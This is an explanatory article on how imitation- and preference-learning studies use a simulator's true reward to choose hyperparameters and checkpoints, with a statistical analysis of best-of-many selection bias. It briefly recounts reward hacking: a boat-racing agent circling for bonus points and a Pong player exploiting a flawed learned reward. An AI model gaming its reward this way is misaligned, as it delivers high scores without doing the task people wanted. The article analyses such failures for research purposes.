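# Tuning and model selection on the true reward in imitation and preference learning research

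## What is reward learning meant to save, and why do its experiments contain a true reward?

Reward learning, loosely defined, is the branch of machine learning that uses human examples or judgements, rather than a scoring formula for the task, to train a program to act. It includes imitation learning, which starts from recordings of somebody doing the task well, and preference learning, which starts from comparisons between two short pieces of behaviour. Researchers developed both for tasks where nobody can write a good formula, but they mostly test them in simulators that already have one. Using this formula only to grade the finished program would be harmless. However, researchers often also use it to decide which of many trained programs to keep, which a user with a real task and no formula cannot do.

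### A robot that has to walk

A common test is a simulated robot that must learn to walk. *Humanoid*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for its Gymnasium test environments, describes one with a torso, two arms and two legs. Every 0.015 seconds of simulated time, a control program called the *policy* receives 348 numbers about the body, such as joint angles and speeds, and sends back 17 torques for the joints. After each action, the environment gives one number, the *reward*. An *episode* is one run from the starting position. It lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 simulated seconds, and stops early if the torso is no longer between 1 and 2 metres above the ground, which usually means the robot has fallen. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the return.

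Somebody had to write that reward. While the robot is up, it comes to roughly this:

$$r = 5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2 - c$$

The 5 is a bonus for staying up, $v$ is forward speed in metres per second, $a$ is the list of torques, and $c$ is a very small penalty for hard contact. A robot that stands still for a whole episode can collect close to 5,000, and walking at one metre per second adds only 1,250. A person chose these weights, which set how much falling matters relative to speed. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* advises anyone with a new robot to start the torque penalty at zero, raise it as needed, and set the height limits to suit the body. The code can also have bugs. In version 4 of Humanoid, one bug kept the contact penalty at zero, and until version 5 another gave the bonus even to a robot outside the height limits.

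The DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated tasks, uses a different formula for the same idea to reward its two-legged robot, Walker. The formula multiplies a score for standing by a score for moving, as *Residual Reward Models* (2025) explains, so a fallen walker gets nothing even if it slides quickly along the floor.

Rewards for some tasks are harder to write than a reward for walking. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a reward from the robot's sensor readings. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a precise reward for driving is hard to design, but anyone can watch expert drivers. A poorly designed reward can also produce high scores and useless behaviour. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective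 on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, recall a boat-racing program that learned to circle forever collecting bonus points and never finished the race.

### Training without the formula

*Behavioural cloning* trains a neural network on demonstrations to predict the demonstrator's action from the robot's state. The robot does not have to move during training. When it later acts on the network's predictions, a small error puts it in a posture slightly outside the demonstrations, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the errors compound until it falls. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used cloning as a baseline. They trained on 70% of the demonstration data and stopped when the prediction error on the other 30% no longer decreased.

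*Adversarial imitation*, the method that Ho and Ermon proposed, lets the robot practise. A second network, the discriminator $D$, looks at pairs of a state and an action and learns to tell the robot's pairs from the demonstrator's. The policy then takes a reinforcement learning step that makes the two harder to tell apart, and the process repeats. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, the two networks pull on one quantity in opposite directions:

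$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\bigl(A_{\text{demo}}[\log(1-D)] + A_{\text{robot}}[\log D]\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the robot's policy, $A_{\text{demo}}$ and $A_{\text{robot}}$ are averages over the demonstrator's pairs and the robot's pairs, and $D$ is near 1 when the discriminator classifies a pair as the robot's. The policy's reward is $-\log D$, a *learned reward* that comes from the demonstrations and changes whenever the discriminator does. The method needs a lot of simulation. On the Gym version of Walker, Ho and Ermon ran 500 rounds of 50,000 steps each, or 25 million steps in total.

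*Preference learning* fits a learned reward to comparisons. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, the robot moves about, software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds, and a person looks at two clips and picks the better one. A neural network $\hat r$ assigns a reward to every moment of each clip, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the totals into a probability that the person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$:

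$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

The symbols $o_t$ and $a_t$ stand for what the robot observes and does at step $t$. The probability that the person prefers the first clip is one half if the two clips' totals are equal, about 0.73 if the first clip's total is higher by 1, and about 0.95 if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on $\hat r$, and the person answers more questions about clips of the new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people keep making slips even when the right answer is obvious.

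Researchers claim that these methods save the work of writing a reward formula and need only a small number of demonstrations or preference judgments instead. In Ho and Ermon's Walker results, which are typical of the evidence for learning from demonstrations, the expert's average return was 6,717 and a random policy's was about 1.

| Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Adversarial imitation |
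|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 4,878 |
| 11 | 5,947 | 6,850 |
| 18 | 1,264 | 6,965 |
| 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 |

With 11 demonstrations, each thinned to about 50 state-action pairs, adversarial imitation matched the expert. Behavioral cloning's return fell from 5,947 to 1,264 when the number of demonstrations rose from 11 to 18, although more data should not make a robot walk worse. Each return on this task is a single trained policy's average over 50 episodes, so the most likely explanation is luck in training. Nearly the same training setup can produce a good policy or a bad one, so it matters a great deal who chooses between them.

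Learning a reward from comparisons takes several hundred answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks, including Walker. Their contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 answers is less than an hour of work. They also used 900 comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. Later systems try to get more out of each answer. *PEBBLE* (2021), for instance, relabels all of the robot's past experience whenever the learned reward changes. On the DeepMind walker, *Residual Reward Models* and *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use up to 500 comparisons.

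### Why researchers work where the reward is known

Researchers test methods meant for tasks with unwritten rewards on tasks whose reward function is publicly available, for practical reasons. A simulator scores a thousand episodes overnight at little cost, gives every laboratory the same robot and rules, and produces numbers that groups can compare. Getting any of this from human judges is expensive. Shah and colleagues ran a contest on four Minecraft tasks that have no reward function, and they needed thousands of human comparisons before the ranking of the submitted agents stabilized.

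A known reward also gives researchers a ceiling against which to measure preference learning. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) divide the return of a policy trained on preferences by the return of a policy trained with reinforcement learning directly on the true reward. A ratio near 1 means that learning from comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Researchers can't compute this ratio when the preferences come from a real person, because that person's reward function is unknown.

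Most preference studies also replace the person, for the same reasons. A *scripted teacher* is a program that adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total. Christiano and colleagues already used one alongside their human contractors. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds its teacher from the ground-truth reward, with weights for several goals. Such a teacher is convenient because it never tires or makes mistakes, but people do both. Lee and colleagues therefore defined imperfect teachers: one that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a short-sighted one that gives more weight to the end of a clip, and one that skips a question when both clips are poor. Methods that did well with perfect answers often did badly when the answers could be wrong.

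How much human teachers differ from scripted ones varies by task. Christiano and colleagues found that human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as scripted ones on most of their robotics tasks. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with human ones, but on one set of walking data the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Tests with human teachers tend to be small. In *LEMUR* (2026), the teachers were the researchers themselves, who each answered 200 questions in under half an hour.

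Experiments that use human labels still involve a known reward. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors written instructions, which for the Walker task described a reward function in English. Contractors had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker.

### Producing, reporting, selecting

The true reward can do three jobs in such a study, and only one of them is a problem in principle.

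The true reward can be used to produce the demonstrations or the labels. Ho and Ermon had no human who could steer a simulated walker, so they trained an expert on the true reward and recorded its behavior. Similarly, a scripted teacher can use the true reward to label comparisons. This may make a method look better than it would with human data, since a trained expert is more consistent than most people. But the information reaches the learner through the demonstrations or labels that the method openly requires, so a paper that reports using 11 demonstrations or 700 comparisons has accounted for this use of the true reward.

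Some researchers have also removed other sources of information about the true reward. Humanoid's episodes end when the robot falls, and a learner can infer from this alone that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues regarded such endings as a hidden form of supervision, so in their robotics tasks they replaced them with a penalty that the learner had to discover from the comparisons. In their Atari experiments, they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score.

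Researchers can also use the true reward to *report* the final result. Once the policy is fixed, measuring its total reward does not change it. The learned reward would be a worse measure, because a policy can exploit its flaws. For example, the true score revealed a failure when Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward for the game Pong only to comparisons from the start of training. The resulting player sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and kept up the same rally endlessly.

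The trouble starts when researchers use the true reward to choose among trained policies. Suppose a researcher wants to train the walking robot by adversarial imitation. She first has to set the *hyperparameters*, which training itself does not adjust, such as the size of the networks, the learning rate and the number of discriminator updates per policy update. One complete set of hyperparameters is a *configuration*. Nobody knows in advance which configuration works, and the answer can differ from robot to robot; Lee and colleagues optimised every hyperparameter separately for each environment. So she runs a *sweep*, in which she trains, say, 25 configurations. Training can also go wrong late, so that a robot that walked well halfway through is hopping on one leg by the end. She therefore saves copies of the policy during training, called *checkpoints*, and keeps an earlier one if it has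 the best score, which is called *early stopping*. With 20 checkpoints per run, she has to choose one of 500 policies.

Choosing a configuration requires a score. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses $\lambda$ for a configuration and $J(\lambda)$ for the expected return, in the true environment, of an agent that learns with it. Selecting on the true return means running the candidates in the simulator and keeping the one with the highest measured return. The alternative is a *proxy metric*, a score that needs no true reward. Ho and Ermon's stopping rule for cloning used prediction error on held-out demonstrations, which is a proxy metric because it requires only demonstrations.

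Two of a researcher's 500 policies may predict the demonstrator's actions equally well, even though one walks for the full 15 seconds and the other falls after two. She uses the reward function to tell them apart, so the quality of the policy she publishes depends partly on that reward. Someone with a real robot and no reward function could not choose among the same 500 candidates this way. Choosing by the environment reward is nevertheless common in imitation learning, as *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) points out, although anyone who had that reward could train on it directly.

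Selecting a policy by its true return makes the reward part of the learning procedure, even when each of the 500 candidate policies learned from demonstrations alone. If a researcher generated millions of random policies, without any demonstrations, and kept the one with the highest return, that would be random search, a crude form of reinforcement learning on the true reward. A sweep of 25 configurations uses the reward in the same way, though it gains far less from it.

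Whether the true reward is used for reporting or for selection depends on timing, and the same table can serve for both. On Reacher, a task in which a robot arm must touch a target, Ho and Ermon tried weights of zero, 0.001 and 0.01 for the term that rewards varied actions. They published the true return for each, which is honest reporting. The best weight was 0.001 with 4 demonstrations, zero with 11 and 0.01 with 18, though much of this may be noise because scores vary widely between episodes. A reader who took the best figure at each number of demonstrations would credit the method with returns of −32, −6 and −5, whereas a fixed weight of zero gave −67, −6 and −8.

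## Where does the true return enter a study, and do papers say so?

Formal sweeps are the most visible use of the true return, but it can also influence earlier decisions. The software that trains a simulated robot usually logs the true return during training because the researcher needs it for her final table, so she may have watched it for months before she starts a sweep. Any decision she makes while looking at the log can bring information about the reward into her method. Papers report some of these decisions in an appendix, but many go unrecorded.

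### From prototype to final table

The earliest decisions are about design. A researcher adds a component to her prototype, checks whether the robot walks further, and keeps the component if it does. She may also throw out some demonstrations because the robot scores better without them.

Published ablations, in which researchers remove one component and train again, show how much can depend on a single decision of this kind. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) trains a simulated robot arm to work from camera images in cramped spaces, and one step of its method replaces jerky demonstrations with smoother ones. Removing that step cut the arm's success rate at attaching a leg to a table from 100% of test episodes to zero, although the arm still did two other tasks almost perfectly. Researchers who see these scores during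 development will keep the step, but without a measure of success they would have to rely on intuition about jerky movements.

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) train a reward model on comparisons from old tasks, then adapt it to a new task with a few answers. PEBBLE, the preference learning system they started from, lets the robot explore freely before the first question. Hejna and Sadigh report that they left this phase out because it brought no large improvement on robot-arm tasks.

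After settling the design, the researcher runs her sweep. Lee and colleagues describe part of one in a footnote to B-Pref. They had rebuilt the method of Christiano and colleagues on a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and needed to decide how often it should question the teacher and how many questions to ask each time. On the robot-arm tasks, they chose the first setting from four values and the second from five, which makes up to 20 combinations for these two settings alone.

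A researcher can pick one configuration for all her tasks or a separate one for each. Separate configurations carry more information about the reward. They are also harder to reuse. A learning rate that works for a walker, a four-legged robot and an arm has some chance of working on a new robot too. But for PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0005 and a round of questions every 20,000 steps on Walker, and a learning rate of 0.0001 and a round every 30,000 steps on Quadruped, a four-legged robot. Someone with a new robot doesn't know which of these settings to copy.

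Training then produces a learning curve, and the researcher has to decide which result to take from it. Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, extended PEBBLE so that the teacher can also mark which moments of a clip mattered. He measured the true return over five episodes every 10,000 steps, which over 2 million steps gives 200 measurements and 1,000 scored episodes per run. A researcher can use these measurements for early stopping or report the highest point of the curve.

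Karalus did neither, instead averaging ten runs and scoring each method by how quickly it approached the ideal return. This is also a choice about the curve, and it affects the conclusion because both methods eventually reached the same return and his extension helped only with speed. He acknowledged this and explained that he aimed for speed because a person has to sit through early training.

### 4,200 episodes to choose one checkpoint

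The robot-arm study from Southern California gives an unusually clear account of early stopping on task success. Reinforcement learning on the true reward first trains an expert that knows the exact position of every object and can use a motion planner, a program that computes paths around obstacles. Behavioural cloning then trains a second network to predict the expert's actions from small camera images, and this is the step that uses early stopping. Finally, more reinforcement learning on the true reward improves the cloned policy.

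The team trained the cloning network for 140 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. They had set aside a tenth of the data, so they could have stopped when the prediction error on that tenth was lowest, much as Ho and Ermon did with their cloning baseline. But they noticed that the epoch with the lowest error was not necessarily the one with the most successes. So after every epoch they ran the policy for five episodes under each of six random seeds, and they kept the earliest epoch with the highest success rate. For each task this comes to

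$$140 \times 6 \times 5 = 4{,}200 \text{ scored episodes.}$$

An episode lasts at most 250 steps, so the checks took up to 1.05 million simulation steps per task. Even if every attempt had succeeded in the 109 to 118 steps that the cloned policies averaged on successful episodes, the checks would have taken close to half a million steps. When comparing methods, the team counts 3 million steps per task, one million for training the expert and two million for the final stage, which does not include the checks.

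They kept early epochs, the 12th for pushing a cube, the 13th for lifting a can out of a box, and the 24th for the table. A user who wanted to run fewer episodes could stop at the first perfect score, which would have taken only 360 episodes for pushing. This would not have worked for lifting, because the cloned policy succeeded in 62% of episodes in the final evaluation and so is very unlikely to have ever scored 30 out of 30. The user would have had to check the later epochs to learn that none of them was better.

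In the simulator, each check takes little effort because a line of code tests, for example, whether the cube is within a set distance of the goal. On a physical arm, somebody would have to put the objects back and judge the result 4,200 times.

None of this contradicts the team's claims, because they train on the true reward before and after the cloning step and never claim to do without it. They also measured their final policies on 100 new episodes per seed, separate from those they used to choose checkpoints. However, the same cloning step appears in studies that claim to need only demonstrations. Readers can't tell from a cloned policy's success rate alone whether its checkpoint was chosen this way. This team described the procedure in an appendix.

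### Settings that come with the code

Researchers can benefit from the true return without tuning on it themselves if they copy settings from people who did. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) train three policies at once and give them a bonus for behaving differently, so that the teacher sees more varied clips. They built on the code of an earlier method, QPA. QPA's code extends that of B-Pref, which is built around PEBBLE. They also matched many of their settings to earlier work to keep the comparison fair.

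The newer study uses a learning rate of 0.0005, the value that Lee and colleagues list in B-Pref for PEBBLE on Walker after optimising every setting for every environment. Two of the study's four locomotion tasks use the same Walker robot. The match alone doesn't prove that the value was inherited, but the researchers describe the chain of code linking the two studies. The benefit of the earlier tuning is probably limited, because the researchers did not inherit the tuned learning rate for Quadruped. They list 0.0005 there too, which is five times the B-Pref value.

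Copying settings that worked on earlier robots is reasonable, since even someone whose own robot has no reward function can do it. Christiano and colleagues did roughly this when they took settings that were known to work in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, preference learning researchers often test on the same few tasks that their predecessors tuned on. A learning rate found by watching Walker's true return is a fair default for a new robot, but a study that uses it on Walker benefits from a search that used the true reward for that task.

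The true return can also enter a study through the number of questions. Hejna and Sadigh took the largest number of answers that PEBBLE had used on each task and divided it by 20, which gave them 200 answers for closing a window and 2,500 for sweeping a block into a hole. The second budget is more than twelve times the first, though both tasks use the same arm. That difference is useful to know in advance, and someone had to run the tasks and score them to find it. A person starting on a new task has no such figure to divide. *Residual Reward Models* and other recent studies use a limit of 500 comparisons on Walker, which is also one of the budgets that Lee and colleagues had listed.

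Inherited settings can also bias a comparison between methods, in either direction. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) ran the older methods with their inventors' suggested settings but chose the settings for their own method themselves. If they chose by the true return on the test tasks, their method had an advantage. Any such advantage doesn't show in their four ordinary imitation tasks, where the new method scored 1,870 on a running robot against 1,880 for the adversarial imitation of Ho and Ermon. It could matter more in their transfer test, where they used each learned reward to retrain a four-legged robot with two legs disabled, and the new method scored 348 against 176 for the best older one. Better tuning may not explain that large gap, but readers can't rule it out from the published text.

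Karalus took most of his settings from PEBBLE, tuned them briefly with PEBBLE alone, and then used them for his extension. Any mismatch between the settings and the extension therefore disadvantages his own method, which makes his comparison more believable. The absolute scores of both methods may still have benefited from the true return.

### What eight studies disclose

The table below sorts decisions from eight studies by what the researchers disclose about the selection signal. *Stated* means they name the signal. *Implied* means they measure performance only by the true return or task success, and the setting is either one they present as better or best or one that matches the best in a comparison they publish. *Unknown* means they give a value or mention some tuning, without enough detail to tell what guided them. A value in an appendix is not evidence of selection on the true return,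 since it could come from a default, a guess or a proxy metric. For PEBBLE, the table covers the version that Lee and colleagues ran for B-Pref.

| Study | Decision | What the researchers report | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon (2016) | When to stop cloning | Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | Stated, a proxy metric |
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Weight on varied actions | An adjustment to keep the robot exploring | Unknown |
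| Qureshi and colleagues (2018) | Weights of two extra training terms | Values, and the aim of faster convergence | Unknown |
| Lee and colleagues (2021), including PEBBLE | Every setting, for each environment | Independent optimisation | Implied |
| *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) | Cloning checkpoint | Success rate over 30 episodes per epoch | Stated, task success |
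| Hejna and Sadigh (2022) | PEBBLE's clip length and frequency of questions | Better performance after the change | Implied |
| Hejna and Sadigh (2022) | Questions per session, for each task | Values only | Unknown |
| Karalus (2024) | Settings from PEBBLE, and two new weights | Brief tuning and a brief "sanity check" | Unknown |
| Driss and colleagues (2025) | Size of the bonus, number of policies | Values that match the best in a published comparison | Implied |

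Only one study states that its researchers selected on true task success. They had the least reason to hide this, because their method trains on the true reward anyway. Ho and Ermon also named the signal they selected on, but for a baseline. Their Reacher results at least show how much the choice of weight matters for their own method.

Lee and colleagues almost certainly tuned on the true return, or on the success rate for the robot arm, because they optimised all settings and describe no other measure of performance. They could have used a proxy, such as how well the learned reward predicts the teacher's answers about new clips, but they don't mention one. They also tuned the ordinary reinforcement learning that serves as the ceiling in their benchmark. Tuning that method on the true return is fair, because it trains on the true return. Tuning PEBBLE in the same way shows how well preference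 learning can do with good settings, but not how well it will do for a user who has to pick the settings without access to the true return.

*PB²* is less clear about whether the true reward influenced its settings. Driss and colleagues write that the true rewards in their locomotion tasks are "used only for evaluation" and that the learning algorithms have no access to them. That could be accurate even if the researchers looked at those rewards when choosing settings. In the appendix, they vary the size of the bonus from 0 to 1 on one Walker task and find that 0.25 works best, the value they use in their main experiments. They also try two to five policies and find that three or four work best, and they use three in their main experiments.

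They may have fixed both settings first and checked them afterwards, which would fit their remark that three "appears to be well-chosen". Even if they did choose the settings from these curves, the published comparison covers only one of the four locomotion tasks on which they used 0.25. For simpler navigation tasks they doubled the bonus to 0.5 and write that these tasks benefited from the higher value, so they must have compared the two values or at least expected a difference. They also mention a limited search over the settings of another network, but don't name the score that guided it.

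The two entries for Hejna and Sadigh show how disclosure can vary within one appendix. Hejna and Sadigh explain that changing the clip length to 25 steps and asking questions more often also improved PEBBLE, which was fair to the baseline but also suggests that they were comparing scores. They give no reason for the number of questions per session, which ranges from 8 to 20 across the simulated arm tasks. Elsewhere they mention that, unlike on the main robot-arm benchmark, they spent no time tuning how they generated training data for a second robot arm, which implies that they did tune it on the main benchmark.

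Some of the unknown entries warrant more suspicion than others. Qureshi and colleagues set one of their weights to 1 when the goal was a reusable reward and to 0.001 when the goal was a good policy. A factor of a thousand suggests some experimentation, but they don't report any. Christiano and colleagues adjusted a single setting in their robotics tasks and explained that a robot whose learned reward keeps changing needs to keep exploring, which is a reason that doesn't depend on scores. Karalus checked the weights of his two new terms, which ended up at 0.25 and 0.23, but he doesn't name the score he checked them against. The true return is the obvious candidate because he logged it throughout, but he could also have used how well the reward model fitted the teacher's answers.

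Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often researchers select on the true return. Hussenot and colleagues call the practice common in imitation learning, and nothing in these eight studies contradicts them. But eight studies are too few to estimate a rate for the field, and only one of them dates from 2025 or later. A larger count would also face the problem of missing information, as four of the nine entries above are unknown. To settle those, somebody would have to look for sweep scripts in the released code or ask the researchers.

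## How does picking the best of many runs change a score?

Picking the highest-scoring of many trained policies raises the published score in two ways. Some of that policy's score is luck, since a policy that happened to get easy test episodes is more likely to be picked. The chosen policy is also usually better than most of the others, and the researcher used the true reward to find it. Testing it again on new episodes removes the luck but not the improvement, which a user without a reward function could not have obtained.

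### Winning by luck

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the highest estimate is on average too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. This gap shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes a simulation error in the original paper, reports an average gap of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart.

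*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a thought experiment in which a researcher sweeps 100 identical configurations. The top score still tends to rise with each configuration she adds. If each has a 50% chance of success in each episode and she tests each on 20 episodes, the best of the 100 will score about 77% on average.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) re-examines published results on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games. The reported scores for one method, SUNRISE, came from trying eight configurations with three runs each and keeping the best configuration for each game. The paper applied the same procedure to DER, the older method that SUNRISE was supposed to beat, but varied only a dummy hyperparameter, a setting that changes nothing. Picking the best of eight identical configurations raised DER's score enough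 to explain much of SUNRISE's reported advantage.

### Separating luck from improvement

Real configurations are not identical, so a model needs room for both effects. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of policy $i$, meaning the success rate it would have over endless episodes, and let $y_i$ be the score the researcher measures:

$$y_i = q_i + e_i$$

The error $e_i$ is the luck of the test episodes. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s_c$, and that the error is independent of quality and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s_e$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores are normal too, with standard deviation

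$$S = \sqrt{s_c^2 + s_e^2}.$$

The highest of $N$ scores will on average be some number of standard deviations above the mean. This number, $m_N$, is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives it as an integral, which for the maximum reduces to

$$m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the density of a draw at $x$, $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that all the other draws are below $x$, and the factor $N$ is there because any of the draws could be the highest. There is no simpler exact formula, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, so people compute the integral numerically. It comes to 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.97 for 25, 2.51 for 100 and 3.04 for 500. The expected score of the winner is therefore

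$$E[\text{reported score}] = \mu + m_N S.$$

The next step is to work out how much of the excess $m_N S$ is real. Quality accounts for a share $s_c^2/S^2$ of the variance in scores. For normal distributions, the same share applies to any single score: if a policy scored 10 points above the mean and the share is one half, its expected quality is 5 points above the mean. *SAGE* (2026), a method for optimising prompts, uses this *shrinkage factor* to discount the measured gains of its candidates. The researcher picked the winner by looking only at scores, so the factor applies to the winner as well, and multiplying it by the excess gives

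$$E[\text{winner's true quality}] = \mu + \frac{s_c^2}{S^2}\,m_N S = \mu + m_N\frac{s_c^2}{S}.$$

The difference between the two expectations, $m_N s_e^2/S$, is luck.

### 25 configurations, 20 episodes each

Suppose a researcher trains a robot arm by imitation in 25 configurations. The resulting policies succeed in 50% of episodes on average, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, so $s_c = 0.10$. She tests each policy on 20 episodes. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard deviation of the measured rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20}$, or about 0.112, which is $s_e$. The two combine to $S = 0.15$, and

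$$\text{reported score} \approx 0.50 + 1.97 \times 0.15 \approx 79\%,$$

$$\text{true quality} \approx 0.50 + 1.97 \times \frac{0.10^2}{0.15} \approx 63\%.$$

So the winner beats the average policy by 29 points on paper. About 16 of these points are luck and 13 are real improvement.

These figures are approximate, because a success rate cannot exceed 100% and real returns are often far from normal. The Atari re-examination found that for most games the scores were skewed, had heavy tails or fell into separate clusters. The share of the gain that is real also depends on how much the configurations differ. If $s_c$ were 0.20, the reported score would be 95% and the true quality 84%, and about three quarters of the gain would be real. Imitation methods that are very sensitive to their settings are closer to this case.

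The winner is often not the best policy in the sweep. The best of the 25 has an expected success rate of $0.50 + 1.97 \times 0.10$, or about 70%, so the researcher missed out on almost 7 points by choosing on noisy scores. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, who study the same problem in tests of competing business policies, call this loss *regret*. They distinguish the winner's score minus its own true value from the winner's score minus the true value of the best option, and show that the difference between the two is always the regret. In the example,

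$$16.4 - 9.8 = 6.6 \text{ points.}$$

A paper can therefore exaggerate its winner by 16 points while exaggerating what the method could achieve with ideal settings by only 10.

### More episodes

Testing each policy on more episodes reduces $s_e$ but does not change $s_c$. In the table, only the number of episodes varies, and the 25 configurations stay the same.

| Episodes per policy | Scored episodes in total | Reported score | Winner's true quality | Luck, in points | Improvement, in points |
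|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 87% | 61% | 26 | 11 |
| 20 | 500 | 79% | 63% | 16 | 13 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 72% | 68% | 4 | 18 |
| 500 | 12,500 | 70% | 69% | 1 | 19 |

Testing each candidate on more episodes lowers the winner's reported score and brings it closer to the winner's true quality. The actual improvement from selection grows, because more accurate scores make it easier to find the better policies. A researcher who tests more carefully to avoid overestimating the winner therefore also gets more information from the true reward. According to the figures in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the scores of 25 candidates need a correlation of about 0.86 with true quality before the top scorer has an even chance of being the best. In the example the correlation is $s_c/S = 0.67$, and raising it to 0.86 would take about 70 episodes per policy.

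Both effects grow with the number of configurations, but at a decreasing rate. With 20 episodes per configuration, the best of 5 has a reported score of 67% and a true quality of 58%, while the best of 100 has a reported score of 88% and a true quality of 67%.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured regret in an actual sweep. It first used 250 training runs per configuration and task to establish which settings were best for DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It then chose settings from a few of those runs, as an ordinary study would, and recorded the regret, which is how much true performance the choice lost. With ten runs or fewer, as is common in published work, choosing separately for each task lost several times more than choosing one configuration for all tasks. So researchers who tune for each environment separately,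 as Lee and colleagues did for B-Pref, use the reward for every task but may still miss the best settings.

### 20 checkpoints of one run

The formulas assume independent candidates, but checkpoints of a single training run are related because each policy develops from the one before it. If the run went badly, all 20 may be poor, and choosing among them can only exploit differences within that run.

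A simple model of this dependence gives the true qualities of any two checkpoints a correlation of $\rho$. The variance available to selection then falls from $s_c^2$ to $(1-\rho)s_c^2$. With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.8, 20 checkpoints, 20 new episodes per checkpoint and the same $s_c$ as before, the selected checkpoint has an expected reported score of 72% and an expected true quality of 53%. With 20 independent policies, these figures would be 78% and 62%.

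Because the checkpoints are related, the real improvement falls from 12 points to 3, while the gain from luck rises from 16 points to 19. Each checkpoint is still scored on its own 20 episodes, so any of them can get a lucky score, and luck has more influence on which one wins because their real differences are smaller. Testing all checkpoints from the same starting positions would reduce the luck, because an easy set of positions would then raise every score. If training collapses late and the robot can no longer walk, the checkpoints differ much more and early stopping brings a larger real gain.

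The Atari re-examination shows how much the choice of checkpoint can matter. The published result for CURL, another method on the benchmark, used the highest of ten evaluations during training. When the re-examination scored DER the same way, DER scored far above CURL's published result. CURL had seemed the better method because its best-of-ten scores had been compared with ordinary scores for DER.

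A sweep of 25 configurations with 20 checkpoints each therefore amounts to fewer than 500 independent draws. Entering $N = 500$ in the formula gives a reported score of 96%, which is too high. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) plots the expected best score against the number of policies tested, using an estimator that makes the same assumption of independence.

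### Why new test episodes are not enough

The usual remedy is to choose the winner on one set of episodes and report its score on another. In the example, this lowers the reported score from 79% to about 63%, which is an unbiased estimate of how well this policy works. Likewise, the Southern California robot-arm team's 62% for lifting a can is not inflated by luck in choosing the checkpoint, but it still includes whatever the team gained by using 4,200 episodes to choose it.

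New training runs are a stricter test. In the example, $s_c$ covers all the differences in quality between policies, including those due to the *random seed*, which sets the network's starting weights and the other chance events of training. A lucky seed is a real advantage for someone who will use that policy, but it isn't evidence that the settings are good. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that the best-looking settings can depend strongly on the seed, and recommended separate seeds for tuning and testing. If seeds and settings each account for half of the variance $s_c^2$, retraining the winning configuration on new seeds would lower its expected success rate from 63% to about 57%. That is still 7 points above the average configuration, and the researcher needed the true reward to achieve this gain.

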